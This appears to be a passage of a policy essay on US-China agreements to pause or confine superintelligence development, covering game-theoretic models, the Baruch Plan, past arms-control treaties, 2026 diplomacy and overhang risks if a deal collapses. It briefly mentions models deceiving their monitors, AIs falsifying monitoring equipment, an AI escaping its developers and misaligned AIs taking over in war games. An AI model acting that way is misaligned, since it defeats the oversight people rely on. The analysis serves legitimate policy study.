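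Gan's model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets that inspectors learn. If the equipment really costs a few billion dollars, exposing those secrets may be a bigger drawback than the expense. The model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, although in practice one could restart the race by mistake.

In the model's game, governments expect a 40% chance of catastrophe from a race, but the model's simulation gives 80%. If governments believed the 80% figure, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research would make the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation would then be possible only until month 10.4. Even when every condition holds, both countries could still end up racing, because each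 would cheat if it expected the other to.

The assumption about what counts as a successful breakout matters even more. The model treats the follower as having won a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, perhaps to gain a military advantage, before the leader recovers. If only finishing first matters, the follower in this example has no reason to cheat, and the main danger is that the leader will.

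## Whether rival governments would agree, and for how long

In 1946, the United States proposed giving an international body sole control of a dangerous technology, atomic energy, but the plan failed. Rival governments have signed other agreements since, and a few have lasted for decades.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. Advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that a simple ban on bombs, enforced by inspectors, would not work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what each country intended to do with its plants.

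The advisers instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and license harmless work such as medical research. Any such plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

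President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). His version allowed only the Authority to do research on atomic explosives, because it had to know more than anyone else to recognise illegal work. The plan therefore confined this research to one international body, and Baruch's reason for letting that body do it also applies to AI.

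Baruch added that violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its technical knowledge.

### Why neither side accepted the other's plan

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the production, storage and use of atomic weapons, and destroy any they had within three months. Committees would discuss how to check compliance. Only the United States had any bombs, about nine by the end of that year, so Gromyko's plan would have disarmed it while leaving Soviet research alone. Baruch's plan would have let foreign officials run Soviet mines and plants while the Americans still had their bombs.

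Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he probably would not have given it up under any plan. Soviet officials also expected America's friends to outvote them in the Authority.

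In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the vote had no practical effect. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, diplomats haggled until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with much weaker powers.

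American overconfidence made a deal harder, because a government that expects to stay ahead for decades has little reason to trade its lead for a treaty. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed four.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that some supporters may be cautious or cynical. They also describe policymaking around the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as muddled. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That explains the Soviet objection to foreign-run mines, but the order of the steps seems at least as important, since neither government would accept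 being defenceless while it waited for the other.

A pause on AI would avoid part of this problem, but only until somebody builds a superintelligence. Until then, no country would have to give one up before it could trust the inspectors, and the United States and China could stop large training runs on the same day. Restricting development to one international project is more like Baruch's plan, because outsiders would have to stop first and trust the project's members to share the results later.

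### How long other agreements lasted

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I (United States and Russia) | 1994–2009 | Both countries met its limits, and it expired on schedule |
| New START (United States and Russia) | 2011–2026 | Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |
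| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Since 1989 | Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers |

The two START treaties worked partly because a little cheating would have made hardly any difference. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, so hiding a few dozen would not have changed the balance. Satellites could count silos, and inspectors could visit bases. Even so, the United States and Russia failed to finish New START before START I expired, and went fourteen months without inspections. New START allowed only one extension, which they used in 2021.

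Russia stopped cooperating mainly because of the war in Ukraine, not a dispute over warheads. China had refused to join talks on a successor, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), a joint declaration by the United States, China and Russia in November 2026 contained no new arms-control agreement.

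The Iran deal is the closest match to an AI agreement in one respect, because its negotiators designed it to give other countries time to respond if Iran broke it. They wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The deal failed because an American election brought in President Trump, who withdrew from it. He needed no one's approval, since President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and attacked the country again in 2026.

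Obama had good reason not to submit the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed two thirds of the votes. New START got 71 out of 100, but the Iran deal would have had no chance. A president who wanted a quick agreement on AI would face the same tradeoff, because bypassing the Senate would make the agreement easier to start but also easier to leave.

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed perhaps 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn the programme's scale until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

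This is a poor record for whistleblowing. If only 3,000 of the employees understood the purpose of the work, one defection in fifteen years is one for every 45,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance that an insider would expose a covert AI project with 200 knowledgeable staff is about 0.4% a year. It would be 87% if each of them had a 1% chance of talking each year. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, so a modern project would probably leak more, but 1% looks too high for a police state.

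The Montreal Protocol has done best because its members had little reason to cheat. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for them, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Some factories in eastern China still broke the rules after 2012, and scientists noticed the extra pollution in the atmosphere about five years later. That was soon enough to protect the ozone layer because it changes slowly, but taking five years to discover a secret AI project could be fatal.

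### What five agreements can show

Only one of the five agreements, the Montreal Protocol, kept its members largely compliant for more than twenty years. The five are not a random sample, and even if they were, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 0.5% to 72%, at 95% confidence. The record would look better if it included the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, which each lasted about thirty years, and worse if it included proposals that nobody signed.

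The history of arms control gives some support to the AI Futures Project's guess that a shutdown would last about a decade. Inspections under New START lasted nine years. But Washington and Moscow kept some limit on their strategic weapons for most of the period from 1972 to 2026 by replacing one agreement with another, so a series of short agreements can last much longer than any one of them.

None of the five agreements banned something that both sides thought could decide who would dominate the world, so the reasons they lasted or failed are more informative than how long they lasted. Agreements did better when cheaters could gain little and honest members had an alternative to the banned product. MIRI's draft would provide a partial alternative by letting people use existing models, but a cheater who reached superintelligence could come to dominate the world.

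Inspections can also expose secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also endanger the country that allows it. An inspector who can prove that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to attack the centre.

### What a leader needs to believe before it will wait

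People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing ahead, no matter what its rival does. Gan's payoffs have this form. Carlsmith thinks the race may be more like a stag hunt, in which each hunter would rather help catch a stag but will chase a hare if the others seem likely to give up the hunt. If so, a country would rather hold off when it is confident that its rival is holding off too.

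Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that rushes ahead alone has a 50% chance of causing human extinction. If neither country rushes, the chance is 10%, and they end up sharing influence over the future. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a future that it leads at 1, and a future that its rival leads at *r*. A shared future is worth the average, (1 + *r*)/2. Waiting is then better when

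0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2 > 0.5, so *r* > 0.11

A government would have to regard its rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction before it chose to rush. But few governments believe in a 50% risk. If the risk of rushing is *x*, and waiting always cuts it to a fifth, as in Carlsmith's example, the answer changes:

| Value of a future the rival leads (*r*) | Waiting is better if the risk of rushing exceeds |
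|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

A 10% risk of extinction may be enough to justify stopping from humanity's point of view, but a government that puts *r* at 0.5 would still rush at that risk. Convincing leaders of the danger and making them less afraid of each other are therefore partial substitutes, and a treaty probably needs some of both.

The same numbers show why the two countries might disagree about which deal to make. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the leader is sure to win a race. Carlsmith assumes that each country thinks its rival less careful than itself, so the follower puts the risk from the leader's victory at 60%. Either agreement reduces the risk to 10%:

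| Outcome | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wins a race | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A restriction with a project the leader controls | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A pause that ends in a shared future | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Both countries prefer either agreement to a race, but the leader wants the restriction and the follower wants the pause. If both instead thought that a race carried a 10% risk and an agreement 2%, the leader would get 0.90 from the race and only 0.74 from the pause, so it would refuse the pause. It would still accept a restriction that it controlled, which would give it 0.98. The follower would get 0.49 from that restriction and 0.45 from the race, a small enough gain that it might refuse out of pride or distrust.

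These values assume that a pause and a restriction are equally safe. MIRI would put the risk of the restriction much higher, which would make the pause more attractive to both countries.

### What the United States, China and middle powers would gain and lose

#### The United States

Under a pause, the United States would give up most of the value of its lead, and its AI companies would lose the growth that investors have already paid for. In return, the country would be protected from its own companies' mistakes as well as from China's. Under MacAskill's version of a restriction to one international project, the United States would keep a majority of the votes, but allies could block the most important decisions.

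US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right about chips, but Chinese models have been only months behind American ones. Officials who judge the whole race by chips could overestimate the American lead, as General Leslie Groves did when he predicted how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb.

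Some leaders may also want superintelligence because of the power it would give them. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could build and control a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, though he doubts that anyone could control it. Uncertainty is another reason for governments to hesitate. Clark explains in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence. The United States could follow that advice and still pay for inspection technology now, but the advice weighs against signing an agreement with no expiry date.

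#### China

A pause on MIRI's terms would offer China more than it could expect from losing a race, including a veto over when development resumes. MacAskill's proposed restriction would offer China money and access to the project's AI, but no veto. A Chinese government that expected to win, or that thought superintelligence was far away, would have little reason to accept either.

American export controls make China less likely to win, which makes a tie more attractive to China. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which could make chip controls harder to enforce, because enforcement is easier while a few companies in friendly countries make the best chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may legally buy, as they try to develop their own.

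RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) argues that the United States could threaten cyberattacks on any data centre that broke an agreement, but might not need to, because many leading Chinese academics already warn that AI could threaten humanity. Such a threat might keep China in an agreement it had already chosen to join, but using it to force China to sign would probably confirm the fear that the agreement was a trap.

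#### Middle powers

Countries without frontier AI companies have little to lose from a ban. In an unrestrained race, they would share the danger but have almost no influence over the result. A pause would protect them, though MIRI's draft would at first give them no seat on its Executive Council. However, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would lose sales of advanced chips or the machines that make them.

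Confining development to one international project would offer chip-supplying countries more than a pause would, because the project would need their chips and they could demand votes in return. Countries with neither chips nor money would get much less, and would have to trust the project to pay them later, when it might no longer need them. The middle powers could get better terms for either a pause or a project by negotiating together before Washington and Beijing reached a settlement.

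### Public opinion and the companies

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement proposes a conditional pause but does not specify who should build superintelligence afterward. According to *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line*, some critics objected that the signatories did not know how to carry out a ban safely.

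The institute's own poll, published around the same time, found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. The results suggest that a slowdown is popular, but they do not show how many voters would accept lower share prices or Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

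Company leaders increasingly support restraint if everyone else joins in. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would favour a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. In June, Anthropic argued that it should be possible to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The number of signatories later grew to about 1,337. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that they include the chief executive of Anthropic and senior scientists at its main rivals. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to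 slow down alone.

Company leaders made more promises in September. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. A company that makes a conditional promise gives up nothing until its rivals accept the condition. The promise is still useful to a government that wants to act, because companies would find it harder to oppose a rule they had asked for.

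### Official positions in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has taken some control of AI releases without accepting limits on development. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to new frontier models for testing. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government can evidently stop a model's release quickly, but a pause would require it to stop training as well, and for much longer.

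Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. When American officials talk about leading the world in SI, they usually mean AI in general, including today's chatbots.

At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called SI "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Other reporters heard "globalist" instead of "robust", which would leave more room for national rules. With either word, his position rules out MIRI's treaty and an international project for now.

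Chinese leaders sound more willing. At the same summit, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject yet in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

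The essay makes it harder to claim that Beijing does not understand the danger, but it does not show that China would stop. Xi also calls AI an engine of economic growth, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to cooperate. American officials could test how serious China is by proposing a joint trial of inspection equipment, which would require little from each side.

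### What the two governments have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone hotline. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it AI.

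Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the talks include no commitment to slow development. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

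According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is the most specific promise so far, though nobody has explained how either side would check that the other was keeping it. It also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not prevent a company from building superintelligence.

The competition continued during the talks. Three days before the two presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain the relationship. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in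 mid-December, and tariffs are likely to be a main subject.

A warning channel is one of the early steps in MIRI's gradual path to a treaty, so supporters of a pause can count it as progress. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and did not sign their first limits on strategic weapons until 1972. If AI keeps improving at its present speed, nine years is too long. Even a signed agreement might not last, since cooperation in Gan's main example ends in the nineteenth month.

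Carlsmith's stag hunt gives governments some reason to try anyway. If each government assumes the other will refuse, both will race, and the assumption will look correct. Modest public steps can make cooperation seem more likely before either side risks much. Trump's promise to block regulation does the opposite by giving Chinese officials a reason to expect a race.

### Events that could change political will

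Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and notes that governments have made enormous efforts before when they cared enough. Supporters of a pause and supporters of a single international project differ somewhat on which events might bring about that change.

| Possible event | Which plan it would help most | Whether it had happened by early December 2026 |
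|---|---|---|
| A frightening accident that kills few people or none | A pause or a supervised slowdown | Partly: a serious security incident at OpenAI came shortly before the employees' July statement |
| Clear evidence that AI is speeding up AI research | Any of them | Yes, at Anthropic, though METR's estimate is uncertain |
| Proof that a leading model is secretly working against its developers | A pause | Not in public, although insiders describe models that deceive their monitors |
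| One company pulling far ahead of all the others | A restriction | No |
| A new American president elected because of fears about AI | A supervised slowdown, as in Plan A | No; the next presidential election is in 2028 |
| Mass unemployment caused by AI | A pause or a supervised slowdown | No |

ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) links the July statement to the incident at OpenAI. Two months later, the United States and China agreed on the warning channel. The timing suggests that incidents can influence governments a little, but other events that summer may have mattered more.

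A larger shock would not necessarily produce an agreement. The destruction of Hiroshima persuaded many people that the world needed international control of atomic weapons, but it also persuaded Stalin to build a bomb as fast as possible. By contrast, within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

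One plausible explanation is that Hiroshima showed what a country could do to others with the bomb, while the missile crisis showed both leaders that they might lose control and die. If so, an AI that wins a battle or breaks an enemy's codes would probably speed up the race. An AI that escapes from its developers would be a better argument for stopping, if people could still recapture it.

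## What happens if an agreement breaks down

An agreement may end before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely. Developers might then race faster than if governments had never made one, because of *overhang*, the compute and unused methods that build up during the agreement and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

### Why the next race could be faster

Suppose governments forbid frontier training while factories keep making AI chips. The new chips run existing models for customers, and their number grows every year. Researchers also think of better methods that nobody is allowed to try on a large scale. When the agreement ends, developers can use all the chips and methods at once. Without an agreement, they would have used each improvement as it came, with at least some time to study one model before training the next.

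Extra chips matter most once AI systems do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes an intelligence explosion driven by better software, such as new training methods, which would not have to wait for factories. The more chips people already had when the explosion began, the more AI researchers and experiments they could run.

In July 2026 Tom Davidson estimated how much this would matter for Plan A, the supervised slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan's new data centres to firewood that people pile up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year (10^0.7) until the end of 2033, and then about 1.6-fold a year (10^0.2). It therefore grows by

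10^(3 × 0.7) ≈ 100 times from 2030 to the start of 2033

10^(0.7 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 100 times again by 2040

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, and a ten-thousandfold increase is four:

collapse in 2033: 5² = 25 times faster

collapse in 2040: 5⁴ = 625, or roughly 600, times faster

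An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Several of these inputs are judgements. The growth rates describe what the plan would allow, and the year is an assumption. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so nobody has measured how much faster extra chips would make one. In December 2025 the same team added a warning to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo's rough estimate is milder than Davidson's. He thinks developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month from it in 2033.

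Cotra's simple model offers a partial check. If developers used ten times as many chips only for experiments, research would go √10, or 3.2, times faster. If the chips also ran ten times as many AI researchers, it would go ten times faster. The AI Futures Project's fivefold estimate falls between the two, but the choice makes a big difference after four steps:

| Speed-up from ten times the chips | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
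|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5× | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 10× | 4 days | 53 minutes |

The 53-minute figure is not credible. One reader of Davidson's post objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips people have. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result, for example, would still take a week. If such waiting made up 5% of the original year, or 18 days, the explosion would take 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040 at the fivefold rate. That is still very fast, but it would give other governments weeks to react instead of hours.

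The calculation covers only chips, but a cheater could also immediately adopt every published algorithm that governments had banned, because Plan A keeps research public. By the late 2030s, companies in many countries would have the chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion, and a government that expected someone else to start one might decide to start its own first.

### When an agreement is worth the risk of collapse

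How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. Davidson points out that if an ordinary race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk was only 10%, filling the world with chips could make things much worse.

Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe without an agreement, *h* the risk if an agreement holds and *c* the risk if it collapses. An agreement reduces the overall risk if its chance of collapse is below

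(*d* − *h*)/(*c* − *h*)

Suppose *h* is 5%. Someone who puts *d* at 10% and *c* at 50% should accept an agreement only if its chance of collapse is below 11%. Someone who puts *d* at 99% and *c* at 99.5% should accept it even if its chance of collapse is 99%. The risk of collapse is therefore a much stronger reason for people who are fairly optimistic about AI to reject Plan A than for people who share MIRI's view.

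### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction* as a safeguard against the overhang. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy the data centres its rival had built since signing, leaving both with roughly as many chips as they had before.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests combining two ways to let each country shut down the other's new chips. The chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China built its own in Canada. If Chinese troops moved in, the American operators would presumably destroy their chips to keep China from using them. An attack in Mongolia should also be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on Virginia.

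The idea resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, except that countries would agree beforehand to keep their data centres vulnerable. Friedman doubts that vulnerability would produce stability, and complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land instead of countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo expects some countries to volunteer in return for money, access to the data centres and the power of being able to seize them, but he thinks arguments over who may destroy what could make the negotiations fail.

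#### Finding the breach and reaching the chips

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation soon enough. If monitors are equally likely to find a breach at any moment, then to have a 95% chance of finding it in time, they must find it, on average, within a third of the time available. With Davidson's figures, that average is five days in 2033 and less than five hours in 2040. The violator could also copy its model and discoveries out of the data centre as it worked, and keep its advantage after losing the chips.

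Kokotajlo proposes that frontier data centres publish records of their research as it happens, so that rival companies and governments could raise the alarm at once. Monthly audits would give a cheat up to a month before being discovered. Live records should be effective against open violations, but a government planning a secret intelligence explosion would first try to falsify them, and it might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their models to refuse to look for such weaknesses, although researchers who want to strengthen the equipment also have to look for them.

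Destroying the chips could take too long as well. A country that cheated might secretly disable the shutdown codes, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests forbidding each country from keeping forces near its own sites. But the arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the second group. China and Europe could also cheat together.

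#### Why the nuclear comparison fails

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would choose not to, because it would expect to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation also deters countries from launching nuclear missiles, and everyone wants that restraint. Under Plan A, however, destroying data centres is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear would protect a country that cheated.

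The punishment would also be extraordinarily expensive. Robots and chip factories could quickly replace the lost data centres, so the plan puts those robots and factories in zones where the rival can destroy them too. By then, robots and chip factories would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on its chip exports, and expects far greater pressure against an attack like this.

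China would have a further reason to hesitate to punish an American violation. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Each country would also keep some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, with the United States holding 80% of these and China 8%. If China punished a violation, it would go from having more than half as many chips as the United States to having a tenth as many. An American threat to punish China would be more believable, because carrying it out would make the United States relatively stronger.

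Suppose a government thinks losing its data centres and factories would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. If an attack would remove the danger completely, the government should attack when it puts the chance of catastrophe above 20%. If the attack would only halve the danger, because the cheat had already copied its model elsewhere, the chance would have to be above 40%. Both figures would rise as the economy came to depend more on AI.

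Kokotajlo replies that the cost of destroying chips is meant to be high. If it were low, countries would threaten each other's data centres over a tariff. He thinks they should use ordinary diplomacy for most disputes and destroy chips only to prevent something worse. He accepts that the threat could fail. In his example, companies have made real progress on alignment and a new American president favours AI. They announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced, but they think things will probably turn out fine, so they do nothing. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race, because people would have had several more years to study the problem, and the other governments would have judged the remaining risk too small to justify an attack.

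This is a reasonable argument that the plan is better than no plan. It offers little reassurance to someone who thinks a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable, because leaders might well tolerate that risk. It also depends on governments having time to judge the risk, and if a project started in secret, a few days of hesitation could be too long.

Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy most of the economy. It would also violate a principle that Bessent says Trump and Xi have accepted, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

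### Freezing chips and improving software slowly

Governments could instead limit the overhang by halting the construction of AI data centres and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software, as Davidson proposes. The result would look much like Habryka's Plan A*. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use every known method, but they would need a long time to make more chips.

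One drawback is that the models might be harder to understand. More efficient future models might reason in *neuralese*, streams of numbers that have no plain meaning for people, instead of in written words. Developers with few chips would have more reason to adopt neuralese than those with plenty, who could run large models that still write their reasoning down. Davidson replies that people will need to learn to align such models eventually, and that more readable AIs could help.

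Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about the extra compute that safety may require. Suppose a reliable way of aligning AI needs ten times as much compute. If the stock of chips grows fivefold a year, developers make up the difference in about 17 months. If the stock doesn't grow, they have to do everything at a tenth of the speed. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than bigger versions of familiar ones, because alignment methods that work on today's models may fail on the new kinds.

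Software also leaks more easily than chips, which would help covert projects. Davidson would reduce this danger by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters. Developers could also design software and chips so closely together that the best programs ran badly on other chips.

Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software-led progress because changing course would be easier. If software proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take time. If governments started with chips and later found that they could not reliably monitor or destroy them, they would have to persuade people to give up hugely valuable data centres and factories. Kokotajlo objects that software-led progress is also hard to reverse, but calls Davidson's proposal very reasonable and would be happy with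 it.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, has said that building more data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious danger and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. Engineers can test shutdown codes and monitoring equipment in advance, but nobody can test whether a president ten years from now would order the compute destroyed if that meant destroying half the economy. Freezing chips first therefore seems safer, unless hidden projects turn out to be larger than Plan A estimates.

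### How the collapses would differ

| Arrangement that collapses | Chips available at once | Best AI available at once | Who could race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with chip production continuing | More than when it began | About as good as when it began | The developers that had stopped |
| Pause, with chip production dismantled | Very few | Old models, on whatever chips survive | At first, mainly anyone with hidden chips |
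| Supervised slowdown under Plan A | Up to 10,000 times as many as in 2030, unless rivals destroy them | Up to the level of top human experts | Companies in many countries |
| Supervised slowdown with chips frozen | No more than when it began | Better than when it began | Companies in many countries |
| Single international project | Many, in the project's data centres | Better than anything outside the project | Former members, or whoever seizes it |

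If a pause broke down, even a couple of years of chip production would matter. If the stock of chips doubled every six months, as in Gan's main example, it would be 16 times larger after two years. At the AI Futures Project's rate of speedup from extra chips, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take less than eight weeks. A pause that began before AI could automate research would leave more time, because developers would first have to train models that could do it. MIRI's draft agreement would also make a country that left give up its large clusters, but a nuclear power might refuse.

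Kokotajlo's team has seen agreements collapse in its war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of these games began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A. In one, the two countries restricted compute without checking what people used it for. They cut it so far that researchers made little progress on alignment, and after a few years a new American administration removed the limits. Developers then rushed to build superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games that ended this way. The outcomes depend on what the players believe, so the games are weak evidence of how likely a collapse is, but they show how a pause can use up years without making the next race safer.

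Dismantling chip production would make an agreement's collapse much less dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, the reader who favoured this option estimated that developers going at full speed would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement. The reader also hoped the world would become more peaceful during a long delay, as Europe has since 1926. Another participant replied that people would have gained less from the agreement if AI had not advanced or done much useful work while it lasted, even if the race that followed was slow.

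Plan A's supervised slowdown would leave more safety research and more capable AI assistants, but also the largest overhang. It would also improve China's chances of winning, because China would have more chips relative to the United States and would know the same algorithms. Davidson thinks that if nobody destroyed the data centres, China's industrial strength might well let it dominate the world, which could put everyone under a single dictator. He still expects Plan A to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the danger of Chinese domination.

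If the members of a single project quarrelled and left, each would take home staff who knew the project's methods, and could keep any chips on its own territory. Several hostile developers would then be at nearly the same level, and teams in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues take the fewest precautions in that situation. MacAskill's project would also have paid for training runs 3 to 10 times larger than usual. If its compute for research were larger by the same factor, the AI Futures Project's rate implies an intelligence explosion two to five times faster, well below the 25 times that Davidson calculates for Plan A in 2033.

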